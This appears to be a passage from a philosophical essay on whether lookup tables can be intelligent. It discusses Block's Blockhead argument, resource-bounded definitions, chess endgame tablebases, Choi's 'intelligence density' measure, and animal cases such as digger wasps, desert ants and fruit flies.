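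Suppose, though, that nobody wrote the table and a cosmic accident put the right marks on the tape. Block says this machine would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would still be of the most elementary sort. Such an accident is logically possible but absurdly unlikely. If one in a million candidate sentences were a sensible reply at a given point, chance would fill just twenty entries correctly about once in 10¹²⁰ attempts. If the accident did happen, there would be no programmers to credit with the intelligence.

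The table's origin therefore matters mainly to someone who has found a table and wants to explain it. They have excellent grounds for believing that something intelligent existed at some stage. But the table's origin doesn't justify a definition that calls the machine itself intelligent, whoever or whatever filled in the table.

### Does the verdict beg the question?

A defender of the definition could also object that Block has assumed what he needed to prove. The definition implies that anything with the right capacity is intelligent, but Block describes a machine that has the capacity and asserts that it isn't intelligent. He may just prefer a different definition, one that mentions what goes on inside the machine.

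Block answers with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking black against the first and white against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, waits for the reply, and plays that reply on the first board, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. Once you know how Jones does it, you stop thinking he is a chess genius, though you haven't changed what you mean by "genius". Block takes this to show that our ordinary concept already allows performance to be misleading. He also doesn't think he has to supply a full theory of intelligence, since a definition of life which implied that paper clips are alive would be wrong even if its critics had no better one.

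The chess story supports Block less than he suggests. Jones's method depends on having two strong opponents, and against only one he would probably lose quickly. A defender of a behavioural definition can therefore say that we change our minds about Jones because he lacks the general capacity to play good chess, which is a fact about his behaviour. Blockhead has no such weakness during its hour of conversation, so the story doesn't show that we would still care how a performance was produced if it held up in every situation. The paper clips are a better comparison, but only for people who find it equally obvious that a list cannot think.

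Block says the machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, and he admits that he cannot say much more about it. Šekrst and Skansi try to go further by distinguishing between computing an answer and solving a problem. They argue that a huge lookup table only computes answers, because a solution has to be elegant, efficient and self-sufficient. Elegance is as hard to define as richness. Efficiency is easier to measure, but it changes the objection from what retrieval is to how many resources it uses.

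Some people who define intelligence by behaviour want, in Carnap's spirit, to replace the ordinary concept with a more fruitful one, and will accept a few odd results. Block says this reply would carry some weight if anyone had given the slightest reason to expect the behavioural definition to be fruitful, and that behaviourist psychology suggests the opposite. A defender who could show that the definition leads to good research could weigh that benefit against the odd result that Blockhead counts as intelligent. But Blockhead is a counterexample for anyone who claims the definition captures what intelligence is.

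### Putting a limit on resources into the definition

The most promising reply is to change the definition, as Dennett proposed in 1978 when he responded to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in Cincinnati. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had described the task of intelligence as averting the exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step of a problem multiplies the work. Dennett's amended definition requires the capacity to reply sensibly in a way that averts this explosion, which excludes Blockhead but presumably not people.

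Block first responds that the amendment concedes his point, because it sets a condition on how the system produces its replies, which is what psychologism requires. This seems right, though the condition is modest. One could often check it by measuring how much a system stores, without any theory of how it thinks.

He also finds the amendment ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a cleverly reduced version of Blockhead might qualify, with a fairly small set of stored conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's. If a system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since our minds may use methods that would fail on longer problems. Shieber removes much of this ambiguity by applying the limit to memory, so that the storage a system needs must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. People seem to meet this condition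 easily, because a brain does not have to double in size for every further bit it hears. Shieber denies that the condition is an arbitrary patch, because it excludes memorising every answer, which is what seemed unintelligent about Blockhead.

Levesque's addition example shows the effect of such a limit more clearly than conversation does. A person who cannot add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A gives the sum for every possible list. The person turns to the chapter for the first number, the section for the second and so on through twenty levels, then copies out the answer without doing any addition. But the book needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, and Levesque estimates that the universe contains only about 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to hold about 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

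Book B is no longer than a pamphlet. It contains the sums of all pairs of single digits and four short procedures for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Someone who memorises it can produce the same answers, and Levesque argues that this person really has learned to add, even without knowing that the procedure is called addition. With small changes, the book would work for lists of any length.

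The example also shows that a memorised table isn't a problem in itself. Levesque considers a device that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, which was at the limit of what engineers could build when he wrote. Someone who uses it to add up twenty numbers, keeping track of what to carry, is still doing addition, but in base ten billion instead of base ten. But if the task is only to add two ten-digit numbers, the device gives the answer in one step, and its user has learned no general method.

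Levesque infers from this that nobody could fake an unrestricted conversation in Chinese either, because conversation is more complex than adding twenty numbers. The inference is weaker than the example. We understand addition well enough to see that any compact method that works for all lists would amount to addition, but we don't understand conversation that well, so there may be compact methods that produce sensible replies in a way we wouldn't call intelligent.

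Block suggests a computer that needs no exponentially growing table. It could start with the position and velocity of every particle in your body and calculate how your fingers would move on the keyboard when you read a question. It would give your answers, and it could go on for ten years by repeatedly solving the same equations. Block thinks it would be calculating the paths of particles, not thinking about the question. He extends the claim to machines that simulate your neurons or your psychology, but says this part of his case is incomplete. Shieber reports that Block later told him the claim about simulating a person's neurological processes went too far.

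These simulations are much less convincing counterexamples than the table. Something inside the computer corresponds to your remembering a name or rejecting a bad answer. Different questions lead to different processes there, whereas Blockhead answers every question the same way, by finding a row.

In the most ambitious version of the reply, which Aaronson describes, a compact program that could pass the Turing test would seem to need representations of abstract concepts and abilities to learn and reason, because it is hard to explain how else it could pass with so little memory. On this view, two systems could behave identically, yet one could have a mind and the other lack one because only the first is efficient. Aaronson finds the idea extremely interesting but is reluctant to take a position on it. He argues that people who say a computer can't possibly pass the test have to talk about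 resources, since a finite lookup table could pass if resources didn't matter.

A definition based on decisions can include such a limit fairly naturally. Black, a programmer who started from Block's paper, defines intelligence in a blog post as making good decisions quickly with limited information. He counts a program's own code as part of the information it uses, so an astronomically long list of answers does badly. Wang's requirement that a system work with insufficient resources has a similar effect, as do measures that reward compression. Legg and Hutter would have to add the amount of computation used to their formula to get this result.

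### What sensible behaviour is evidence of

A definition of intelligence has to fit every possible case, but evidence of intelligence only has to be reliable in the world we live in. Shieber illustrates the disagreement over Turing's test with two comparisons. Block's side thinks intelligence is like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so someone can have the symptoms without the illness. The other side thinks it is more like fluency in Italian. If Pietro has just talked to you for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to say he is only pretending to be fluent. But even if intelligence is like a cold, symptoms that are very hard to fake can be excellent evidence of it.

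Shieber uses this to defend the test while accepting that Block is right in principle. He compares it to an interactive proof, a method from computer science in which someone shows an ability by answering random challenges. In a simple case, a person without the ability can only guess and is right half the time, so the chance of passing twenty rounds is about one in a million. More rounds make the remaining doubt as small as anyone likes, though the result is still not a logical proof.

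To apply this to conversation, suppose we say that a system has a general capacity if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible inputs. We try k inputs chosen at random and accept the system if it gets more than three quarters of them right. The probability of accepting a system that lacks the capacity is less than

$$e^{-k/16}$$

This is about 1 in 500 with 100 inputs and less than 1 in 10²⁷ with 1,000. Once we are confident of the general capacity, we can rule out a complete table, because it would not fit in the universe.

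The weak point is the random choice of inputs. Levesque notes that a book with 10²⁰ of the 10²⁰⁰ sums would almost never contain the answer to a randomly chosen list. But judges tend to ask familiar questions, such as where you grew up and what you think of the weather, and a modest store of replies could cover many of them. Suppose stored replies and tricks give the system a 90% chance of handling each question, independently of the others. It then has about a 12% chance of getting through twenty questions without a mistake, but only about 1 chance in 38,000 of getting through a hundred. A short, predictable conversation is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, as Weizenbaum's secretary showed, while a long one with unusual questions that build on earlier answers is much stronger evidence.

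The same reasoning applies to other kinds of decisions. We can learn little about how a player chooses from a perfect record in the two-lever game, because a lookup table for the game fits easily on a computer. A test provides better evidence when it has far more possible situations than the system could store and the examiner picks among them unpredictably. A system that still chooses well must be using some structure in the problem rather than a stored answer for each situation.

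Ruling out a complete table doesn't show that the system is intelligent. Shieber claims only that Block's argument fails to discredit the test, and accepts that some other argument might succeed. The system could still depend on a concealed human operator, or on a compact mechanism that nobody has thought of yet and that we would not call intelligent if we understood it. An examiner can search for the operator, but the unknown mechanism is harder to exclude, although it becomes a less plausible explanation as the range of things the system does well widens.

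## Chess endgame tables and multiplication tables: lookup that exists

Programmers have built complete tables of answers for small parts of chess. These endgame tablebases cover every position with up to seven pieces on the board, counting the kings. They let us test our views about lookup on something that exists, whereas nobody could build Blockhead, Ned Block's machine that looks up every reply. Multiplication tables are a smaller example, and simple enough that we can work out how much memory the answers take.

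### Working backwards from checkmate

A tablebase records whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss if both sides play perfectly, and usually how far away the win is. A program fills it in by working backward from the end of the game. Suppose White has a king and queen against a lone king. Because the board is symmetrical, the program needs to consider only ten squares for the black king. The white king and queen have at most 60 and 62 squares, which makes 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 arrangements, each with either side to move. The program works through them as follows.

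1. It finds every position in which White has already checkmated Black.
2. It marks every position in which White has a move that leads to one of these. White wins there in one move.
3. It marks every position in which all of Black's legal moves lead to a position already marked as a win for White.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, one move further from the end each time, until it finds nothing new. Whatever remains is a draw.

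For example, suppose the black king is on c8, the white queen on h7 and the white king on c5. White moves the king to c6. The black king can then go only to b8 or d8, and the queen gives checkmate on b7 or d7 respectively. The program finds this sequence by starting from the two checkmates and working back to the first position.

Captures and pawn promotions change which pieces are on the board, so programmers have to build the tables for the resulting sets of pieces first. Each extra piece also makes the table much larger. These are the sizes for Syzygy, a widely used set whose seven-piece part dates from 2018:

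| Pieces | Positions | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | 26 KB |
| 5 | 26 billion | 1 GB |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | about 2,000 TB (estimate) |

The seven-piece tables use only about a third of a bit per position. Storing "win", "draw" or "loss" separately for every position would take at least 1.6 bits each, so even these lookup tables must rely on regularities among the positions and not only on brute force.

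### Perfect up to seven pieces

Within its range, a correctly built tablebase never turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, because a chain of checked positions connects every result to the end of the game. Some of its wins take more than 500 moves, far more than any person could plan. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used tablebases to identify people's mistakes and noted that even the world's best players make a fair number of them in these positions.

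Perfection here means getting the best result against a perfect opponent. In a drawn position, the table treats all drawing moves as equally good, though one of them may set a trap that most people would fall into. A strong human player might therefore choose a better move against a weak opponent.

The seven-piece table has no entry for a position with eight pieces, so it gives no move. The chess site Lichess has hosted a partial 68.8 TB eight-piece table since 2025. It contains about 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but, by the site's estimate, about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in practice.

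### Chess with and without search

A chess engine such as Stockfish can play from any position. It tries moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on. It estimates how good the resulting positions are and works back from the estimates, assuming that each side picks its best move. A program builds a tablebase in a similar way, but the engine starts from the position on the board and usually has to stop searching and use an estimate before it reaches checkmate.

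Chess strength is measured on the Elo scale, where a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%. *PAWN* (2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3692 and the original Stockfish 2747. Recent versions evaluate positions with a neural network but largely keep the classical search, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

Searching more positions doesn't guarantee a good judgement. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and evaluated its position as almost certainly won. Its opponent, the engine Leela Chess Zero, had built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break. Stockfish continued to evaluate its position as winning for over 100 moves, but the game was a draw.

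In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess without searching. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. To play, a program uses the network to predict the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction, without working through the opponent's replies.

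The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although its training data contained only 1.33% of their starting positions. Results like this rule out retrieval of whole positions, as in a tablebase. Ruoss and colleagues take them to rule out memorisation, but the network may still rely on memorised fragments, such as common ways to trap a king.

Its strength is harder to judge. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. In overwhelmingly won positions, it sometimes switched between plans and failed to win, so the researchers had Stockfish choose among its best moves there. A few of its moves therefore depended on search. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer to say "master", because nobody has tested such networks in slow games. *Tracing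 the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a related network won five games against one player rated above 2100, but there is little other evidence from outside online play.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer network that scored 2374 without search, compared with 2299 for the 2024 network on the same scale, and used about one fifty-sixth of the computation per move. An engine that combined this type of network with search beat Stockfish in several online tournaments.

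Search still greatly improves play. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a single network played at 1,658 without search and at 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move.

### Which of them decides?

In the sense that worked best for puzzle-solving, a system decides when it compares options and selects one. The engine does this at every level of its search. The program that uses the network does it too, because it compares the predictions for all the legal moves.

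A program that plays from a tablebase also compares its options, so all three decide. The table stores the result of each position rather than a move to play, so the program looks up the position that each legal move would lead to and chooses the move with the best result.

This is a problem for anyone who would exclude Blockhead because it has nothing to compare. Its programmers could have stored a mark for every possible reply and had the machine pick the one with the highest mark. It would then decide, in this sense, while still doing little except retrieval. So whether a lookup table makes decisions can depend on how its makers arranged it.

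The three chess programs differ more in how they get the values of moves than in how they compare them. The tablebase program looks them up, the network estimates them, and the engine calculates them by looking ahead. But these methods overlap. Engines store values for positions they have already examined, in case another order of moves leads to the same position, and many use tablebases when few pieces are left.

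Networks may also look ahead to some extent. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that a chess network represents its own future best moves. They also cite a study in which a smaller network often found the winning move in its middle layers, but its last layer replaced it with a safer one. If so, the network compares candidate moves before the program makes its own comparison at the end.

The difference between the tablebase program and the other two, the network and the engine, is clearer in an unfamiliar position. If we add an eighth piece, the tablebase program usually has no values to compare, while the network and the engine choose moves as before.

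### Three ways to multiply

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a measure that separates stored answers from a general method. It is called intelligence density:

$$I(S)=\frac{\log_2 N(S)}{C(S)}$$

N is the number of independent outputs that the system S can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help you describe the other. C is the length in bits of everything needed to specify the system, including its stored data. Scratch paper doesn't count towards C.

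Choi compares a table of the 100 products of single digits, a table of the 10,000 products of numbers below 100, and the method taught in school. The school method uses the small table plus about 100 bits of rules for carrying and splitting numbers into digits. With Choi's lengths, the formula gives these values:

| System | Outputs N | log₂ N | Length C in bits | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of 100 products | 100 | 6.64 | 700 | 0.0095 |
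| Table of 10,000 products | 10,000 | 13.29 | 70,000 | 0.00019 |
| School method, one-digit numbers | 100 | 6.64 | 800 | 0.0083 |
| School method, two-digit numbers | 10,000 | 13.29 | 800 | 0.017 |
| School method, ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰ | 66.4 | 800 | 0.083 |

For the larger table, Choi gives 0.00005, which does not follow from the formula. A base-10 logarithm would give about 0.00006, so Choi may have mixed up the bases. The length of 70,000 bits is also too low, because it allows 7 bits per product and the largest product, 9,801, needs 14. Correcting this halves the density to 0.000095. The count of outputs is too high, since the 100 single-digit products include only 37 different numbers. None of these corrections changes the main comparison.

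For single digits, the small table has a slightly higher density than the school method, because the method's extra rules aren't needed. For two-digit numbers, the school method's density is almost 90 times that of the large table, and it keeps rising with the number of digits because the method's length stays the same. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject if its density grows without limit in this way, and merely memorises if it needs more storage for each new answer.

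Choi's formula leaves out whether the answers are correct. Someone who always carries the wrong digit could have the same density as someone who multiplies properly. Choi accepts this and treats correctness separately, but a definition of intelligence based on decisions has to include it.

### Is efficiency part of what we mean?

These examples suggest amending the definition of intelligence to good decisions per unit of memory, time or data. Eliezer Yudkowsky has similarly suggested measuring how powerfully a system steers outcomes and dividing by the resources it uses.

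A supporter could argue that the ordinary concept of intelligence already includes efficiency. Many people would hesitate to call a table intelligent once they knew what it was, even if it solved the same problems as a person. An obvious difference between the two is how much storage the table needs.

Critics can reply that hardly any definitions of intelligence mention resources. By one count, only two of the 71 in Legg and Hutter's collection do. Mentioning them may also be unnecessary, because solving problems in many situations includes solving problems with time limits, and a giant table running on ordinary hardware would fail badly at those. Some people would also call a table intelligent if it cured cancer and proved astonishing theorems.

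The tablebase is a better test of this disagreement because it exists and isn't obviously wasteful. Lookups are fast, and it uses less than half a bit per position. If engineers could shrink it to the size of a fingernail and make it almost free, I doubt many people would start calling it intelligent. Legg and Hutter's example of a rat with human abilities supports the same conclusion.

So the resources lookup requires probably aren't the main reason people deny that tables are intelligent. They may care more that the table only retrieves answers, or that it is useless once there is an eighth piece on the board. The amendment might still be a good replacement for the ordinary concept of intelligence, but then it has to give sensible results in other cases.

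### The calculator and the logic gate

Dividing by resources favours small, simple devices. By Choi's formula, the school method reaches a density of 1 at 121 digits and about 8,300 at a million. With unlimited paper, the density of its 800 bits of rules and products would have no upper limit.

An ordinary pocket calculator doesn't get this result, because it handles only a fixed number of digits. Choi makes the same point with an adder, a circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length. Doubling the number of digits takes about twice as many components, so the density stays roughly constant. By Choi's standard, the circuit therefore computes sums without knowing addition.

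But devices with a fixed range can still score implausibly high. Choi assigns a density of 0.25 to a single logic gate, which has two possible outputs and a description of about 4 bits. The school method must handle 31-digit numbers to exceed that. A human brain, which Choi estimates to hold about 10¹⁴ bits in its synapses, would need 2^(2.5 × 10¹³) independent outputs to equal the gate.

Choi replies that covering many subjects lowers density, and that the test of knowing is whether density keeps growing, not how high it is. By this test, the gate does not outrank the brain. However, brains, chess engines and the school method all pass, so the test can't rank them by intelligence.

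Counting only good decisions, over a wide range of situations, would reduce the problem but not remove it. A thermostat controls a room's temperature with one line of code and may make more good decisions per bit than any person. Instead of dividing by bits, a better amendment would give each system the same memory and time and measure how well it decided across many situations. The thermostat would do badly because it has no use for the extra memory.

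### Learning the answers by heart

Suppose a woman who can multiply on paper memorises every product up to 99 × 99. This adds 9,900 products to the 100 she already knows. At Choi's 7 bits each, her method grows from 800 bits to 70,100, and its density for two-digit numbers falls from 0.017 to 0.00019. She now gives the same answers faster, so it would be strange to say she has become less intelligent.

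The fall is so large because the calculation covers only her multiplication. The new entries add less than one part in a billion to the 10¹⁴ bits in her whole brain. If we count her brain's capacity instead of its contents, nothing changes. But if memorising has only helped her, even a tiny fall is in the wrong direction.

Choi accepts that memorising lowers density but says that it makes answering faster. The woman still knows how to multiply, because she can work out 743 × 862 on paper. Someone who had memorised the 10,000 products without learning the method could not, although both would give the same answer to every two-digit question.

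With a fixed limit on memory, memorising would count against her only if it left too little room for something more useful. Memorising would also raise her score on questions with a short time limit. This is closer to how we usually judge people than dividing their score by everything they have stored.

### How many seconds is a gigabyte worth?

If the amendment counts both memory and time, somebody has to decide how to weigh one against the other, because nothing in the programs themselves determines the right weighting. Suppose that two chess programs play equally well, but one needs 1 GB of memory and 10 seconds per move, while the other needs 10 GB and 1 second. If a second counts as much as 2 GB, the first program's total is equivalent to 21 GB and the second's to 12 GB, so the second is more efficient. If a second counts as much as half a gigabyte, the totals are 6 GB and 10.5 GB, and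 the first is more efficient.

Even for a single program, the value of extra time depends on how much it already has. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches per move added only 137 rating points, much less than earlier increases had. A much smaller version of the network reached a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 searches, while the full network reached about 3,114 with 10,000. The extra searches didn't make up for the smaller network, though each one presumably took less computation.

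We also have to decide whether to count work done in advance. Ruoss and colleagues' network can play without search because thousands of days of Stockfish computation had already gone into its training data. A tablebase takes a lot of computation to build but very little to use. If we count this earlier computation, the average per move falls with every game, so a system would seem to become more intelligent just because people used it more. If we leave it out, we ignore how much preparation a system needed. Chollet's efficiency of learning counts training, which is part of the preparation, but it does not measure how well the finished system decides.

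It is more sensible to weigh a system's use of a resource by what else it could have done with that resource. A second matters much more with two seconds left on the chess clock than in a game by post, and a gigabyte matters on a full phone but hardly at all in a data centre. An action-oriented definition can account for this by making the effects of using time and memory part of the situations in which a system is tested. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't penalise the use of either, so someone would have to add both penalties and specify how scarce each resource is in each environment.

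## A wasp, an ant and a fruit fly: intelligence relative to an ecological niche

Whether a system uses its memory well depends on where it runs, and some people say the same about intelligence in general. On this view, we can't say how intelligent a system is until we know its ecological niche, meaning the situations it has to cope with.

A defender of an action-oriented definition can use this idea to answer the objection that the definition counts a lookup table as intelligent. The defender can accept that a table which always decides well in its niche really is intelligent there, and argue that it looks stupid only because we imagine it somewhere else. Ned Block's conversation machine, for example, has a niche made up of hour-long typed conversations, and it has a sensible reply to every remark in that niche. Alternatively, the defender can argue that no such table could exist, because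 real niches are too varied and changeable for anyone to fill in a good action for every situation, so whatever succeeds in them must compute or learn.

Someone could give both replies by saying that a complete table would be intelligent but will never exist. However, in the accepting reply, intelligence is just success in the niche, while in the denying reply, success is evidence of how the system works.

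### An hour's walk through a city

Thórisson gives the main argument for the denying reply. Even an hour's walk through a city involves too many interactions between relevant variables for anyone to work them all out beforehand and store them in a lookup table. New situations may resemble earlier ones but never match them in every detail. Any agent in the physical world therefore has to handle new situations as they arise, and for Thórisson the purpose of intelligence is to find out what knowledge the agent needs and to produce it.

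This is right about the number of situations, but a table needs separate rows only for situations that call for different actions. No two winter evenings are physically identical, yet a thermostat needs only two rows for all of them, one for "cold" and one for "warm".

The size of a lookup table also depends on whether the features of a situation interact. Suppose a pedestrian has to respond to 30 features, each either present or absent, such as a cyclist, a red light or a closed pavement. If the right response to each feature doesn't depend on the others, 30 tables with two rows each are enough, but if the right action depends on the whole combination, a single table needs 2³⁰ rows, or about a billion, to cover a single moment.

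Thórisson's argument works for a person in a city, where many features interact, but it doesn't show that everything that succeeds in the physical world computes or learns. Whether an animal does either depends on its niche, and we can check this for animals whose behaviour researchers have studied closely.

### The wasp that inspects her burrow

The digger wasp *Sphex* is the standard example of an animal that behaves like a simple program. She paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the inside, then comes out and pulls it in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual version of the story, an experimenter did this forty times and she never pulled the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for behaviour that seems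 intelligent but is mechanical, and Daniel Dennett used the story in his books for about thirty years.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported it in 1879, and found that the results had been mixed from the start. In another colony of the same species, Fabre's wasps saw through the trick after two or three attempts. Keijzer also collected later versions of the test:

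| Researcher | Wasps | Result of moving the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Several colonies of *Sphex flavipennis* | Up to 40 repeats in some colonies, two or three in another |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900 | One *Sphex ichneumonea* | Pulled the prey straight in after four to seven moves |
| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats, then pulled it in |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
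| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 repeated all 15 times, 10 broke the loop, 5 gave up searching, 4 did not finish for other reasons |

Keijzer concludes that the familiar story is misleadingly one-sided, which is fair, since many wasps do break out of the loop. But Brockmann's study, the most systematic one, partly supports the story. The most common outcome, seen in 12 wasps, was to repeat the visit through all 15 moves. The test then ended, so we don't know how much longer they would have continued.

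The repeated visits may also be useful. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the burrow to turn round, so a wasp that skipped the visit would have to learn another way of getting into position. Brockmann listed six natural reasons why prey might be missing when the wasp comes out. She thought going back in was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards.

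An invented example shows how such a habit could save time. Suppose a visit takes 10 seconds, while skipping it loses the prey one time in fifty, and replacing lost prey takes an hour. Skipping the visit would then save 10 seconds but lose an average of 72. A wasp that always goes back in does well as long as the prey rarely moves, and wastes a lot of time only if somebody keeps moving it.

This fits the accepting reply, because the wasp's routine is sensible in her niche and looks stupid only when an experimenter interferes. However, we can learn little from the test about whether she works like a lookup table. A table that lists an action for every history can include a row for "the prey has moved four times" with the action "pull it straight in". Neither breaking the loop nor staying in it would therefore prove whether she thinks or follows a table.

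One of Teschner's wasps, number 91, nested on a steep slope, where her caterpillar slid away each time she let go of it to turn round. After six failures she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the opening, and braked it with her legs while she turned.

Baerends found that a wasp of the species he studied looks after several nests at once. When she inspects a nest, the state of the larva and its food supply affects how many caterpillars she brings for the rest of that day and even the next. He showed that these visits were inspections by changing the contents of artificial plaster nests. If a wasp had three nests, each in one of five states, a table of all the combinations would need 125 rows, and each additional nest would multiply that by five. But one rule with five rows, applied to each nest in turn, would give the same results. A wasp could manage with stored responses at these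 sizes, so her niche doesn't prove the denying reply right.

### How a desert ant gets home

The desert ant *Cataglyphis* is a better case for it. These ants search for food in North African salt pans with few landmarks. According to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*, a trip can cover up to 1,200 metres before the ant takes a direct route back to its nest. The ant uses path integration, keeping an estimate of the direction and distance to the nest and updating it as it walks. Its compass depends mainly on the sun's position and the pattern of polarised light in the sky.

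If the ant walks distances dᵢ in directions θᵢ, measured anticlockwise from east, the way home is

$$\mathbf h=-\sum_i d_i(\cos\theta_i,\ \sin\theta_i)$$

For example, an ant that walks 30 metres east, 40 metres north and 30 metres west has covered 100 metres, but its nest is 40 metres due south. The ant's nervous system may not use this formula, but it has to reach roughly the same answer.

Displacement experiments show that the ant depends on such an estimate. If a researcher picks up an ant at the food and releases it somewhere else, it walks in the direction and for roughly the distance that would have taken it home from the food, and then starts searching for the nest. *Accuracy and spread of nest search behaviour in the Saharan silver ant* (Pfeffer, Wahl and Wolf, 2020) describes how an ant that misses its nest after a normal trip also searches, in a spiral.

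Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, tested whether the ants measure distance by their steps. Ants walked 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder. There the researchers lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on pig bristles, shortened others' by trimming them, and let the ants walk home along a much longer channel. Normal ants began looking for the nest after about 10 metres. Ants with shortened legs began after about 6 metres and ants on stilts after about 15 (rounded figures from Sohn, *Ants on Stilts*). This is what we would expect if the ants took as many steps home as they had taken on the way out, with steps 40% shorter or 50% longer.

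Sohn also reports that after a few days the ants judged distance accurately again, as if they had reset their pedometers. They may not have needed a reset, because an ant that walks out and back on stilts takes about the same number of steps each way.

*Walking on inclines* reports that ants carrying food still judge the distance home correctly, so researchers have also ruled out energy use as the main measure of distance. The ants don't just count steps either, because *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector* reports that they remain accurate when part of the route goes over hills, even though they then walk further than the straight-line distance.

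An ant would need an impossibly large table to find its way home by looking up the route it had taken. If it walked 100 stretches of one metre, each in one of eight directions, there would be 8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible routes. Path integration replaces all of these with one direction and one distance. A table could still handle the last step, with a row giving the way home from each of the roughly 31,000 square-metre patches within 100 metres of the nest. But the ant would first have to do the difficult part, which is working out which patch it is on.

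The ant's success is therefore good evidence that it computes, but it still depends on its niche. Its method works only if its legs stay the same length between the way out and the way back, which is nearly always true in nature. When it is false, the ant makes an error of several metres, much as the wasp goes wrong when somebody keeps moving her prey.

### When should a fly learn?

The denying reply also includes the claim that changing niches require learning. Whether they do depends on what changes. Suppose fruit flies have to choose which of two foods to lay their eggs on. They taste both first, and a researcher has made one bitter as a warning that it is the worse choice. The researcher breeds the next generation only from eggs laid on the better food, and so controls how often the warning is correct and how often the same food is best.

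This separates two meanings of "change": how reliably a fly's own experience predicts the best choice, and how often the best choice stays the same from one generation to the next. We expect selection to favour learning when experience is reliable and the best food varies between generations, and to work against it when experience is unreliable and one food is usually best.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a fly that follows its experience chooses correctly with probability r, and a fly that always picks the same food is right with probability f. Learning is the better strategy if r is greater than f. It is better when r is 0.9 and f is 0.5, for example, but worse when r is 0.6 and f is 0.9. The two-lever gamble had the same threshold, since always pulling left did better when the probability that left was the good lever exceeded the probability that a single pull would identify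 the good lever.

If both probabilities are 0.5, the niche is as changeable as it can be, but learning is useless because the past doesn't help predict the future. So the denying reply works only if niches change in ways that experience can reveal.

The flies are also a problem for the accepting reply. A learner in the first of these invented niches and a fly with a fixed preference in the second both choose correctly 90% of the time. If intelligence is just success in a fly's own niche, the two are equally intelligent, although only one learns. Swapping their niches doesn't show much difference either, because the learner drops to 60% and the other fly to 50%.

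### Thermostats, viruses and a chicken that plays games

If success in a niche is enough for intelligence, a thermostat is intelligent in a heated room, and so is a virus in the cells it infects, where it multiplies very successfully. A defender could exclude the virus because it doesn't compare options and so makes no decisions, but she would then be considering how the success comes about, which the accepting reply was supposed to make unnecessary.

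She could instead require more of the behaviour itself. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, proposes an account that favours no species, origin or internal mechanism. On this account, a system is intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. Such a system acts appropriately in a variety of circumstances, adjusts when they change, pursues goals it plausibly has, and changes its behaviour appropriately in light of what has happened to it before. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it deals with only one kind of task, and neither does a virus particle, because it doesn't adjust what it does in light of earlier encounters.

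These features come in degrees, so someone could say that bacteria and plants have a little intelligence. Coelho Mollo prefers a vague threshold, because calling simple organisms slightly intelligent adds little to saying that they have some form of cognition. Experiments would have to determine whether any of them pass the threshold.

Coelho Mollo sets Block's machine aside because the account is a working test for systems that exist or realistically could, and such tests can be expected to fail in contrived cases. This is a reasonable defence of a test, but it doesn't support the reply that accepts the machine as intelligent, because it treats the machine as a case where the test gives the wrong result.

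In *Kinds of Intelligence*, Halina objects to dividing animals into intelligent ones and ones that follow rigid procedures, such as innate programs or simple associations. She argues that innate tendencies and associative learning support flexible behaviour in complex ways. The ant, for example, presumably doesn't have to learn how to combine directions and distances, but this built-in method gets it home from places no ant has been before. Halina thinks "intelligence" is too general a term for detailed scientific work, and would rather study specific abilities, taking each animal's evolution, development and surroundings into account.

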